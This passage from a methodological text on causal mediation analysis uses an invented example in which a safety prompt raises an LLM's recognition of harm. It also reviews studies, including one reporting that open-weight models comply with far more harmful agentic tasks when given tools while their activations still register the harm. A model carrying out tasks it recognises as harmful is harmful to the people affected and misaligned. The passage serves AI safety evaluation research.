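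They also measured trust in the platform, and the results show why a moderated a-path is not enough to establish moderated mediation. Transparency changed the effect of hiding comments on platform trust by nearly 16 points, a clearly significant difference. But platform trust had little association with click intention once brand trust was in the regression, and the index for that route was −1.04 (−2.55 to 0.20).

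As a check, they fitted Model 8, which lets transparency change the direct effect as well. The effect of hiding comments on click intention was 19.7 points lower on the transparent platform. In Model 8, brand trust accounts for −18.95 points of this difference, platform trust for −1.03 and the direct effect for +0.33.

The weak point is that participants rated their trust after stating whether they would click, so the mediator could partly be a consequence of the outcome.

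A companion experiment with 1,173 participants shows how comparing significance levels can mislead. The hidden comments in this experiment contained explicit language unrelated to the brand. Hiding them raised click intention by 5.8 points on the opaque platform (p = 0.014) and by 1.6 points on the transparent one (p = 0.513). The test of the difference between these effects gave p = 0.199, and the published statistics imply an interval for the difference of roughly −11 to +2. Park and De Freitas reported no interaction and fitted a simple mediation model. But they suggest in their discussion that brands are best off when the platform is not transparent, which the data from this experiment don't establish.

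### Harm that models detect but do not refuse

The safety studies below did not use these regressions, but each bears on whether a mechanism found in one setting holds in another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open-weight models respond to the same harmful tasks in a conversational condition, where they have no tools, and in a full tool condition, where they have the relevant tools and are instructed to carry out the request by calling them. The tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests for AI agents.

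Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by amounts ranging from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B (from 93.5% to 78.0%) to 84.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B (from 94.1% to 9.6%). A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools made little difference. Showing the model the tools but instructing it to answer in prose produced 35% to 88% of the final drop, or 23% to 62% when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to call tools.

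Rodríguez and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models fail to detect harm when they have tools. They calculated the difference between a model's average internal activations for harmful and for benign requests, and scored each request by how far its activations lay in that direction. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The direction learned from conversations had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 on conversations and 0.76 to 0.91 on requests that came with tools, so most of the information about harm was still present in the activations when the models had tools.

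They then compared refusals at the same harm score. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation. This suggests that the tools change the b-path, the link between recognition and refusal.

Tools moderate the b-path only if they change the slope between harm score and refusal, which is b₃ in Model 14. If they simply made refusal less likely at every score, that would be b₂. Here the slope appears to be steeper with tools, over the range of these requests. In conversation, the models refused most harmful requests regardless of the score, so the curve was fairly flat. With tools, refusal was close to a step, rare below some score and common above it. A safety prompt that made models register harm more strongly might therefore add more refusals with tools than in conversation, where the models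 already refused most of the requests. We can't tell from this study whether it would, because the researchers did not vary any safety intervention, so there is no a-path to estimate.

An LLM judge scored refusals in conversation, while a program scored them in the tool condition by checking for the relevant tool calls, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap. The directions for harm in the two conditions were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71 (1 would mean identical directions), so equal scores may not mean equal recognition of harm. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so current models that reason before acting may behave differently.

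### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

A safety intervention can also have opposite effects in different languages. In Fukui (2026), *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, groups of ten Llama 3.3 70B agents talked for 15 turns in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui gave a safety instruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents and ran the simulation in English and Japanese, 15 times in each language at each percentage. The outcome was an index of "collective pathology", which rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective speech.

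In English, groups in which every agent had the instruction scored 1.84 standard deviations lower than groups in which none did. In Japanese, they scored 0.77 standard deviations higher (p = 0.038). The intervals for the two languages are far apart, so the evidence that language moderates the total effect is stronger than the evidence that the instruction causes harm in Japanese, where the interval (0.06 to 1.92) almost reaches zero.

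Fukui attributes the reversal to the kind of protective speech agents used. In Japanese, about 89% of it appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person. But the Japanese figure was 89.2% when every agent had the instruction and 89.4% when none did. The instruction did not change this proportion, so it cannot mediate the instruction's effect. It could be a moderator, if telling agents to be protective does harm where protection usually means calling for harmony. Two languages are too few to separate that feature from everything else that differs between them, including whether the safety instruction, which was always in English, matched the language agents spoke.

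This first study was exploratory, and Fukui scored it by counting keywords and punctuation. In a follow-up of 1,174 runs in 16 languages, he divided the languages into two groups of eight according to whether the index rose or fell in the first stage of data collection. Even if the true effect were zero in every language, splitting them by the sign of a noisy estimate would make the groups differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average in the data used to form them. When Fukui fitted the dose-response slopes, the instruction clearly lowered the index in one group, but the slope in the "backfire" group was close to zero and not significant. The data therefore support a benefit that is missing in some languages better than a general reversal.

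The difference between the groups also came entirely from private monologue, which the software identified by parentheses and asterisks, and not from sexual or protective content. Conventions for using those marks may vary between languages. A further study tried the instruction on GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen3 model, but the manipulation check failed because the instruction did not raise protective vocabulary by the 20% minimum Fukui had set in either language.

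### How users react to refusals

When the outcome is a user's reaction, the moderator may be the user's motive. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight exchanges each with a chatbot. Each participant played a role with a stated motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles: full compliance, a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and "partial compliance", which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on.

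Averaged over motives, a direct refusal lowered the helpfulness rating by 3.68 points on a seven-point scale compared with full compliance, and partial compliance lowered it by 1.42. Zheng and colleagues tested whether motive changed these effects by fitting a regression with interactions between response style and motive. The interaction coefficients were negative for helpfulness, and the researchers concluded that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals.

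That conclusion rests on coefficients that the data cannot determine. The regression also contained a term for "misaligned" replies, which meant refusing a benign request or complying with a malicious one. Coding each feature as 0 or 1,

misaligned = refused + malicious − 2 × refused × malicious

This term therefore adds no information to the others, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the ratings equally well. Some combinations of the coefficients are the same in every set, including those that give how much a refusal reduces helpfulness under each motive. The published figures give the following changes in helpfulness relative to full compliance.

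| Refusal style | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −4.05 | −3.30 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.50 | −2.66 |
| Redirection | −3.06 | −2.52 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.28 |

Every style of refusal lowered ratings by less under a malicious motive, largely because participants playing a malicious role rated full compliance 0.63 points lower to begin with. Partial compliance was still the least unpopular refusal under both motives, so the study's main practical finding still holds. It is unclear how certain the differences between the columns are, because the published significance tests apply to the undetermined coefficients. The regression also treated all 3,840 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight. Participants were acting, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they kept to their roles. A person who really wants to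 hurt someone may react differently to a refusal.

### Power and the search for subgroups

Interactions need far more data than average effects. In the running example, the pooled a-path is 2 points with a standard error of 0.4. The difference between the a-paths for plain and disguised requests is also 2 points, but its standard error is 0.8, because each group has half the requests and the difference combines the sampling errors of both groups. If the estimates were the true values, the joint-significance test would detect the pooled indirect effect about 91% of the time but the index only about 65%.

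That assumes a large difference, with one a-path three times the other. If the a-paths were 2.5 and 1.5, the power would be about 22%. Estimating that smaller difference with the same relative precision as the pooled a-path would take 16 times as many requests, or 1,600. The evaluator should also balance the groups when collecting requests, because with only 10 disguised requests among the 100, the standard error of the difference in a-paths would rise from 0.8 to 1.3.

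Park and De Freitas had this problem in another experiment, which tested whether hiding comments worked better when the brand also replied to friendly ones. With 398 participants, they easily detected the effect of hiding comments, but the interaction was unclear (p = 0.164). They repeated the experiment with 2,485 people, and the results showed no sign of an interaction (p = 0.652).

Low power is a bigger problem when the evaluator tests many moderators. Requests differ in many ways, such as topic, length, language and politeness, and each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. An index selected because it was significant will also tend to be too large, since in a small sample only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. As with mediators, the evaluator should name one or two moderators in advance and correct for the number tested.

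Some interactions depend on the scale used to compare effects or on the quality of the scores. Suppose a safety prompt lowers the rate of harmful replies from 40% to 20% in English and from 10% to 5% in Welsh. The drop is 15 percentage points larger in English, but the prompt halves the rate in both languages. The evaluator should decide which comparison matters before looking at the results.

Differences in measurement error can also make the b-path look moderated when it isn't. Suppose the true b-path is −5 for every request, but the judge's within-arm reliability is 0.8 on plain requests and 0.5 on disguised ones. The estimates will be −4 and −2.5, so recognition will seem to matter less for disguised requests when in fact the judge is worse at scoring it. Researchers can detect this with human-labelled runs from each group.

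### Comparing several models

Fitting a separate analysis to each of many models or users gives noisy estimates, and a ranking of them will be mostly noise. For example, the five invented indirect effects in the discussion of bootstrapping were −10, −4, −7, −12 and −2. If these were estimates for five models, each from its own set of requests and with a standard error of 3.6, their variance would be 17, and sampling error would account for about 13 of that. A test of whether the models differ at all would give p = 0.26.

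A *multilevel model* jointly estimates the average effect and the true variation around it. Here the estimated variance from real differences between models would be about 4, and each model's estimate would move towards the mean of −7, keeping 4/17 of its original distance from the mean. The most extreme estimates, −12 and −2, would become −8.2 and −5.8.

Letting both paths vary between models has a consequence for the average. Suppose the a-path is 3 and the b-path −8 in half the models, and 1 and −2 in the other half. The average paths are 2 and −5, whose product is −10, but the average indirect effect is (−24 − 2)/2 = −13. In general,

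average indirect effect = (average a × average b) + covariance of a and b

where the covariance is taken across models. Multiplying the average paths gives the right answer only if models with a strong a-path do not also tend to have a strong or a weak b-path.

The evaluator should also separate differences between models from differences within them. Models that recognise more harm may give safer replies because they are better trained in general, so the evaluator can't infer from a comparison between models what would happen if a prompt raised recognition in one of them. Subtracting each model's mean recognition score from its individual scores keeps this comparison out of the b-path estimate.

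A moderator that is a property of the model, such as size, has only as many independent values as there are models. Ten thousand requests to five models still give only five data points for judging whether the mechanism weakens as models grow.

### What randomising the intervention leaves open

In the running example, the evaluator randomly assigned the safety prompt but not the disguise, because the requests were already plain or disguised. The a-path is therefore a causal effect within each group, and the difference between the groups validly describes how the prompt's effect on recognition varies across these requests. But the disguise may not cause that difference. Fictional requests might be longer, or more often about violence than fraud, and either could explain why the prompt raises recognition less. If the evaluator removed the fictional framing from the disguised requests, their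 a-path might stay at 1.

To learn what the disguise itself does, the evaluator would write each request with and without it, then randomly assign both the version and the prompt. Park and De Freitas likewise randomly assigned which participants saw a transparent platform.

 Rodríguez and colleagues came close to it by putting the same harmful tasks to each model with and without tools.

Randomising the moderator does not randomise recognition. If blatancy affects both recognition and refusal more strongly among plain requests than among disguised ones, the estimated b-path will be larger for plain requests even if recognition has the same effect on refusal for both kinds of request.

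## The assumption of no unmeasured confounding

In the running example, the indirect effect of −10 points is causal only if four conditions hold after the evaluator adjusts for the measured covariates.

| Condition | Invented example of a violation | Does randomising the prompt ensure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounder of X and Y | The evaluator uses the prompt mostly on dangerous topics, which draw more harmful replies | Yes |
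| No unmeasured confounder of X and M | The evaluator uses the prompt mostly on explicit requests, whose harm is easier to recognise | Yes |
| No unmeasured confounder of M and Y | Explicit requests are easier to recognise, and the model also refuses them out of habit | No |
| No confounder of M and Y that X itself affects | The prompt makes the model suspect a test, and suspicion changes both recognition and the reply | No |

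Randomising the prompt does not randomise recognition, so the last two conditions remain assumptions. Liu and colleagues list the same conditions and add that a controlled direct effect requires only that there be no X–Y or M–Y confounding, while natural effects require all four. Only two of the 13 studies they reviewed were randomised trials, and most gave too little detail to judge whether the conditions held.

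### Two worlds with the same data

The evaluator can't detect M–Y confounding by inspecting the data, because two very different worlds could have produced the running example. In world A (both worlds are invented), recognition really does make replies less harmful:

M = 3 + 2X + e

Y = 60 − 4X − 5M + f

Here e and f are independent errors with variances of 4 and 900.

In world B, recognition has no effect on the reply. Both scores depend instead on U, the explicitness of the request, in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation raises recognition by 1 point and lowers harmfulness by 20, because the model has learned to refuse blatant requests:

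M = 3 + 2X + U + e

Y = 45 − 14X − 20U + f

The errors are again independent, now with variances of 3 and 600.

An evaluator in world B who has not measured U will regress Y on X and M as usual. The estimated b-path is the covariance of M and Y within an arm, divided by the variance of M within an arm. The covariance comes entirely from U and is 1 × −20 = −20. The variance of M is 1 + 3 = 4, so

b = −20/4 = −5

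The coefficient on X is then −14 − (2 × −5) = −4, and the fitted equation is Y = 60 − 4X − 5M, the same as in world A.

| Invented data | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recognition, prompt off and on | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Mean harmfulness, prompt off and on | 45 and 31 | 45 and 31 |
| Variance of M within an arm | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of Y within an arm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Covariance of M and Y within an arm | −20 | −20 |
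| True b-path | −5 | 0 |
| True indirect effect | −10 | 0 |
| True direct effect | −4 | −14 |

If U and the errors are normally distributed, the means, variances and covariance describe the data completely. No statistical test can then distinguish the two worlds, however many requests the evaluator has. Normality only simplifies the algebra, because a common cause can reproduce any relationship between M and Y within an arm.

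The difference matters to an operator who wants to replace the prompt with a tool that raises recognition by the same 2 points. The tool would keep 10 of the 14 points of safety gain in world A and none in world B. To find out which world is real, the operator needs an experiment that changes recognition directly.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, express the conditions as a single assumption with two parts, called *sequential ignorability*. With C for covariates measured before the intervention, and ⊥ for "is statistically independent of", it is

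{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

for every m and for x and x′ equal to 0 or 1. According to the first line, the assignment of the prompt is unrelated to how a request would turn out under either condition, which randomisation guarantees. The second line treats recognition as if a random number had set it among requests with the same covariates in the same arm. World B violates this, because explicit requests have both higher recognition and less harmful replies. Every recognition score must also be possible in both arms.

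Under these assumptions, Imai and colleagues prove that the mediation formula gives the natural effects, and that in the linear case without interaction Baron and Kenny's product of coefficients gives the indirect effect.

The second line of the assumption is stronger than it may look, because x and x′ can differ. With x = 0 and x′ = 1, it requires M(0), the recognition score without the prompt, to be unrelated to Y(1, m), the harmfulness of the reply with the prompt on and recognition held at m. This is called *cross-world independence*. Natural effects require it because the evaluator never observes Y(1, M(0)) and has to infer it from other requests. For a request that scores 3 without the prompt, the evaluator predicts how harmful the reply would be with the prompt on and recognition held at 3 by using requests that score 3 with the prompt on. Those requests may be harder, since they score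 only 3 even with the prompt on.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows that cross-world independence can fail even when neither arm has ordinary confounding. In its hypothetical example, the intervention is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. A genetic marker damages natural knees, which slows walking only in people who have not had surgery, and worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life only in people who have. The marker therefore does not confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. But people with the marker would walk slowly without surgery and scar badly with it, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are related.

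A safety prompt that contains a glossary of drug slang could have the same problem. Slang normally makes the harm harder to recognise. The glossary removes this effect, but the model may explain the slang in its reply and so disclose more.

Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds that do not assume cross-world independence. In the earlier invented example with yes-or-no scores, the natural direct effect was −0.13. For the same probabilities, their formula gives a range from −0.34 to +0.06 even assuming no ordinary confounding, and more data would not narrow it.

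*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls cross-world independence the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions. Researchers can avoid it by estimating a different kind of effect. *Interventional* effects replace each request's own M(0) with a score drawn at random from those that similar requests get with the prompt off. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the usual formulas remain valid for such modified definitions without the cross-world assumption. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes another option, *separable* effects, which are defined by dividing the intervention into two components and imagining each switched on alone. These may suit a safety prompt in which some sentences describe harms and others tell the model to refuse. Neither option removes ordinary M–Y confounding.

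### Likely confounders and what adjustment removes

In any set of harmful requests, explicitness and topic are obvious possible confounders. Topic can bias the estimate of the b-path in either direction. Models may easily recognise requests about weapons and also tend to refuse them regardless of that recognition, which would exaggerate the estimate. But when a model does comply, a judge will probably score weapon instructions as more harmful than shoplifting tips, which would weaken the estimate.

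A contrived request can also make the model suspect a test. That suspicion can lead it both to write carefully about harm and to refuse, which raises recognition and lowers harmfulness.

The model's random sampling is a less familiar source of confounding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. One run may open with a cautious phrase, then discuss the harm and refuse. Another run of the same request may open helpfully and do neither. Discussion of harm and refusal will then be correlated across runs, even if the discussion did not influence the reply.

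Adjusting for a covariate fully removes the confounding it causes only if the covariate is measured accurately. If people rated explicitness perfectly in world B, adding their ratings to both regressions would bring the b-path to its true value of zero. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7, three-tenths of the variance in explicitness would remain after adjustment, and the estimated b-path would be (−20 × 0.3)/(3 + 0.3) = −1.8. The estimated indirect effect would then be −3.6 points, although the true indirect effect is zero.

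In world B, a paired design removes explicitness from both ΔM and ΔY, even if the evaluator has not thought of it, so the paired regression correctly gives a b-path of zero. But pairing does not remove confounders that vary between runs. Suppose world C has the same equations as world B, except that U is chance variation in the early tokens and takes a new value in every run.

| Invented data | True b-path | Unpaired estimate | Paired estimate |
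|---|---|---|---|
| World A: recognition affects the reply | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| World B: explicitness affects both scores | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| World C: early tokens affect both scores | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Paired data also let the evaluator partly check this assumption, by fitting a regression that predicts harmfulness in the condition with the prompt from the recognition scores in both conditions. The recognition score from the conversation without the prompt cannot have influenced a reply in a separate conversation, so its coefficient should be zero if there is no unmeasured confounding. The coefficient is zero in world A and −4 in world B, which indicates that something about the request in world B affects both recognition and harmfulness. Random error in the recognition scores can also produce a nonzero coefficient. The coefficient is also zero in world C, so a zero coefficient does not show that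 the b-path is causal.

### Confounders that the intervention changes

If the safety prompt itself makes the model suspect a test, suspicion violates the fourth condition. Suppose that suspicion, S, then affects both recognition and the reply:

S = 2 + X

M = 1 + X + S

Y = 62 − 4X − 3M − 4S

The prompt raises recognition by 2 points, 1 of them through suspicion. Each point of recognition lowers harmfulness by 3, so the true indirect effect through recognition is −6. If the variance within each arm is 2 for suspicion and 4 for recognition, an evaluator who ignores suspicion will again get the equations of the running example.

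| Invented data | a-path | b-path | Indirect | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 2 | −3 | −6 | −8 | −14 |
| Suspicion ignored | 2 | −5 | −10 | −4 | −14 |
| Suspicion added to both regressions | 1 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Adjusting for suspicion corrects the b-path but loses half the total effect, because holding suspicion constant blocks everything the prompt does by raising suspicion, including 1 of the 2 points of its effect on recognition.

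Here the evaluator could multiply the unadjusted a-path by the adjusted b-path to get −6, then subtract that from −14 to get the direct effect. This works because the equations contain no interactions. According to Imai and colleagues, the evaluator may adjust for measured confounders that the intervention changed, but then has to assume that the direct effect for each request is the same at every level of the mediator.

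Without that assumption, measuring suspicion is not enough. The reply Y(1, M(0)) requires suspicion at its level with the prompt on, because suspicion affects the reply directly, and also at its level with the prompt off, because recognition has to be what it would have been without the prompt. VanderWeele points out that the natural effects are then not identified, even with data on the confounder, and offers a sensitivity analysis for this case. The combined indirect effect through suspicion and recognition avoids the problem and is −10 here.

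### The error correlation that removes the effect

Since the data cannot show whether there is confounding, a sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the confounding would have to be to change the result. Imai and colleagues measure confounding by ρ, the correlation between the error in the mediator equation and the error in the outcome equation that includes the mediator. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A confounder that raises recognition and lowers harmfulness makes ρ negative.

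Let ρ̃ be the correlation between M and Y within an arm, which the evaluator can calculate, and σ(M) and σ(Y) their standard deviations within an arm. For any assumed value of ρ,

indirect effect = a × [σ(Y)/σ(M)] × {ρ̃ − ρ √[(1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²)]}

In the running example, σ(M) is 2, σ(Y) is √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and ρ̃ is −20/(2 × 31.6) ≈ −0.32.

| Assumed ρ (invented data) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
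|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | −16.1 | +2.1 |
| 0 | −10.0 | −4.0 |
| −0.10 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| −0.20 | −3.9 | −10.1 |
| −0.32 | 0 | −14.0 |
| −0.40 | +3.1 | −17.1 |

The indirect effect is zero when ρ = ρ̃ = −0.32. Imai and colleagues show that ρ² is the share of the residual variance in M that U explains, multiplied by the share it explains in Y. To remove the effect, this product must reach 0.32², or about 0.10. A confounder that explains 32% of both would be enough, and so would world B's explicitness, which explains 25% of the variance in recognition and 40% of the variance in harmfulness. A confounder that explains less than 10% of either could not remove the effect alone, however much it explains of the other.

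These figures do not account for sampling error. With 100 requests, the 95% interval for the b-path already includes zero when ρ is about −0.13, which requires U to explain only 13% of both.

The likely direction of the confounding matters as much as its strength. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched a television news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally, presented either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.51 points through concern about public order. This estimate would be zero if ρ were −0.68. Imai and colleagues thought the most likely confounder was political ideology, since conservatives may be both more concerned about order and more tolerant of the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect more negative than the estimate. Explicitness,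 by contrast, could undermine the estimate in the running example because it makes ρ negative.

Measured confounders can serve as a benchmark for unmeasured ones. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent*, a study of adolescent mental health, dropped each measured confounder in turn to see how far the estimates moved, then assumed that an unmeasured confounder could move them as far. Suppose topic explains 5% of the residual variance in recognition and 10% in harmfulness. If topic were the only confounder omitted, ρ would be about 0.07 in magnitude, so an unmeasured confounder would have to produce a ρ more than four times as large to remove the effect. This comparison is reassuring only if the evaluator measured the confounders most likely to be strong.

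Researchers often run the analysis on a few selected results. Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024*, studied five kinds of strike and 21 mediators, but ran the analysis on only four of the 105 combinations because it required so much computation. They chose combinations with strong mediated effects, so we don't know how robust the weaker effects are.

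A small threshold means that the result is fragile, but the assumption of no unmeasured confounding may still be true. Anselmi, Binyaruka and Borghi (2017) misread the threshold in *Understanding causal pathways within health systems policy evaluation through mediation analysis*, where they write that the smaller the correlation at which the effect disappears, the less plausible the assumption. Worlds A and B both have a threshold of −0.32, but the true ρ is zero in world A and −0.32 in world B. Imai and colleagues prove that the data place no limits on ρ between −1 and 1, and that without sequential ignorability the linear model is compatible with an indirect effect of any size.

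Their method covers only confounders that precede the intervention, so it does not apply to suspicion that the prompt itself causes. It also does not cover interventions that the evaluator didn't randomise. For those, Ding's *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for the Baron–Kenny Approach to Mediation with Unmeasured Confounding* proposes a related method that allows confounding among the intervention, the mediator and the output.

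### The mediational E-value

When the outcome is yes-or-no, researchers often report an *E-value* instead. *Sensitivity analysis in observational research* (VanderWeele and Ding) defined it as the weakest association, measured as a risk ratio (one probability divided by another), that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. *Mediational E-values* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2019) adapted the idea to confounding between the mediator and the outcome.

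In the earlier yes-or-no case, the probability of a harmful reply with the prompt on was 0.31 if recognition stayed at its level without the prompt, and 0.19 if recognition rose as well. The risk ratio is R = 0.31/0.19 = 1.63, and

E-value = R + √[R(R − 1)] = 1.63 + √(1.63 × 0.63) ≈ 2.65

A confounder associated with both recognition and harmfulness, by a risk ratio of 2.65 each, could therefore account for the whole indirect effect. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger. For risk ratios r₁ and r₂, confounding can change R by at most a factor of r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂ − 1). If r₁ is 2, r₂ would have to be at least 4.4 to account for the whole effect.

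This bound comes from *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) and requires no assumptions about the type of confounder or the form of the regressions. Describing one of the two ratios as the association between U and recognition is an approximation. That ratio measures how U differs between the arms among requests with the same recognition. U can differ there even after randomisation, because a request that the model recognises without the prompt is probably more explicit than one it recognises with the prompt.

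Whether 2.65 is large depends on the requests. Suppose that, within each arm, the model recognises the harm in 80% of explicit requests and 30% of disguised ones, and gives harmful replies to 10% of explicit requests and 27% of disguised ones. Both ratios are then about 2.7. Differences like these would be unsurprising in a set that mixes explicit and disguised requests, so the E-value offers little reassurance if the evaluator has not measured explicitness.

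The E-value also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. The same figures correspond to harmless reply rates of 69% and 81%. The ratio of these rates is only 1.17, which gives an E-value of about 1.6.

There is no agreed threshold for a reassuring E-value. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, a trial of a school health programme, called its E-values relatively small. Most of the significant effects had E-values from 1.29 to 1.57, and the paper warned that a fairly weak confounder could explain those effects. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, described its E-values as relatively high, including one of 1.92 for women.

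The choice of scale can also affect how robust a result seems. *Application of an analytical framework for multivariate mediation analysis of environmental data* reported both measures for one indirect effect. To remove the effect, unmeasured confounders would have to explain shares of the variance in the mediators and the outcome whose product is 0.187, such as 43% of each. That sounds like a lot of confounding, but the E-value for the same effect was 1.55, which makes the effect seem less robust.

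### The dispute over measured mediators

Many regression methodologists accept a mediation analysis that cannot rule out confounding, as long as the researcher words the conclusion cautiously. Hayes, for example, says causal inference depends mainly on research design and theory, which no statistical procedure can replace. On this view, a fitted model shows whether the data are consistent with a proposed mechanism. The check has some value, because a b-path near zero would have been evidence against the theory. Jin and colleagues were similarly cautious when they wrote that their pattern of results "does not establish a compensatory causal effect".

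Critics of this approach reply that readers can't tell from cautious wording how cautious to be. The same hedged sentence would describe both world A and world B, although an operator should act differently in each. An operator who reads that recognition "may partly explain" the safety gain still has to decide whether to buy a tool that improves recognition, and that decision depends on a causal claim.

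Causal-inference researchers ask analysts to define the effect, state the assumptions and report how the result changes when those assumptions fail. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* compares the assumptions to those that observational studies need to estimate treatment effects, so someone who accepts observational evidence elsewhere has no reason to reject it on principle in mediation analysis. The paper also argues that sensitivity analysis must play an essential role.

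But a sensitivity analysis can make an unsupported estimate look more rigorous than it is. A reader who sees a threshold of −0.32 can't learn the true ρ from the same data. The analysis also has its own assumptions, such as linearity and the absence of confounders that the intervention changed. Its defenders can answer that a stated threshold at least gives critics something to argue about. If someone proposes explicitness as a confounder, they can estimate the share of variance it explains in the mediator and in the outcome, then compare the product of the two shares with 0.10.

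Sceptics doubt that researchers should draw conclusions from measured mediators at all. The blog Data Colada argues that virtually every published mediation analysis is biased, because mediators left out of the regression usually correlate with the one included, and the analysis attributes their effects to the included one. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* argues that researchers have largely ignored decades of such criticism from statisticians, and recommends an approach based on experimental design.

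Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, go further, arguing that even experiments cannot overcome some of the threats to mediation analysis. An example from the course notes *Topics III* shows how. In half the units, the treatment switches the mediator on, which produces the outcome, and in the other half it switches the mediator off, which also produces the outcome. The whole effect passes through the mediator in every unit. Yet the treatment has no average effect on the mediator, and the mediator has no average effect on the outcome, so two perfect experiments would give an indirect effect of 0 × 0 = 0. Green, Ha and Bullock conclude that studying mediation requires an extensive programme of experiments.

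Such a programme is far more practical for language models than for people. An evaluator can send each request to a model hundreds of times, with and without a safety prompt, and see whether the prompt raises recognition on some requests and lowers it on others.

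## Setting the mediator by experiment

Rerunning a request does not let an evaluator set the recognition score, because the model determines it in each run. If the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, the evaluator can supply that reasoning instead. A language model computes each token from the preceding text, regardless of who wrote it. The evaluator can therefore combine the safety prompt with the reasoning the model writes without that prompt, which never happens in an ordinary run. Researchers who study people have no comparable way to give someone the thoughts they would have had under the other treatment.

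For a recognition score based on written reasoning, the steps are:

1. Send the request without the safety prompt and save the reasoning.
2. Start a new conversation with the safety prompt and the same request.
3. Insert the saved reasoning where the model would write its own, and close the reasoning section so that the model can't add to it.
4. Let the model write its reply, and have a judge score the reply without seeing the reasoning or the safety prompt.

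The average score of these hybrid runs approximates E[Y(1, M(0))]. In the running example, this average, unlike regression, distinguishes world A, where recognition makes replies less harmful, from world B, where recognition has no effect.

| Mean harmfulness (invented data) | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt off, reasoning written with it off | 45 | 45 |
| Prompt on, reasoning written with it off | 41 | 31 |
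| Prompt off, reasoning written with it on | 35 | 45 |
| Prompt on, reasoning written with it on | 31 | 31 |

In world A, adding the prompt while keeping the old reasoning lowers harmfulness by 4 points, and the new reasoning accounts for the other 10. In world B, the same change lowers it by the full 14 points. The hybrid would also average 31 in world C, where chance variation in the early tokens biased even the paired regression.

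Swapping the reasoning in both directions shows whether the prompt and recognition interact. In the earlier case with yes-or-no scores, the two hybrids would give harmful replies 31% and 36% of the time. The evaluator could then calculate both splits of the total effect from observed replies instead of a fitted model.

The experiment needs fewer assumptions than the regression, but it is less precise. In the running example, harmfulness has a standard deviation of about 32 within each arm. Comparing 50 hybrid runs with 50 ordinary ones would estimate the indirect effect with a standard error of 6.3 points, compared with about 3.6 from the regression. With 400 runs of each kind, the experiment's standard error would fall to 2.2. Using the same requests in every condition usually reduces it further. The evaluator also needs a model that accepts inserted reasoning, which in practice usually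 means one with open weights.

### What inserted text changes

With the safety prompt on, a model might almost never write reasoning that overlooks an obvious harm. If the evaluator inserts such reasoning, the model's reply may reflect the mismatch between the prompt and the reasoning more than the way the prompt normally works. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can calculate how probable each inserted text is with the prompt on and check whether the result holds for the more probable ones. A simpler check is to insert reasoning that the model wrote with the prompt on into a new run with the prompt on. Those runs should average 31, as ordinary runs do. If they don't, the insertion procedure has a fault, such as incorrect formatting.

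Inserting text also does not control what the model recognizes internally. The safety prompt is still in its context when it processes the inserted reasoning, so it may detect the harm and refuse without having written anything about it. Such refusals would be part of the estimated direct effect. A hybrid average of 31 would therefore mean that *written* recognition makes no difference, but recognition the model does not write down could still matter.

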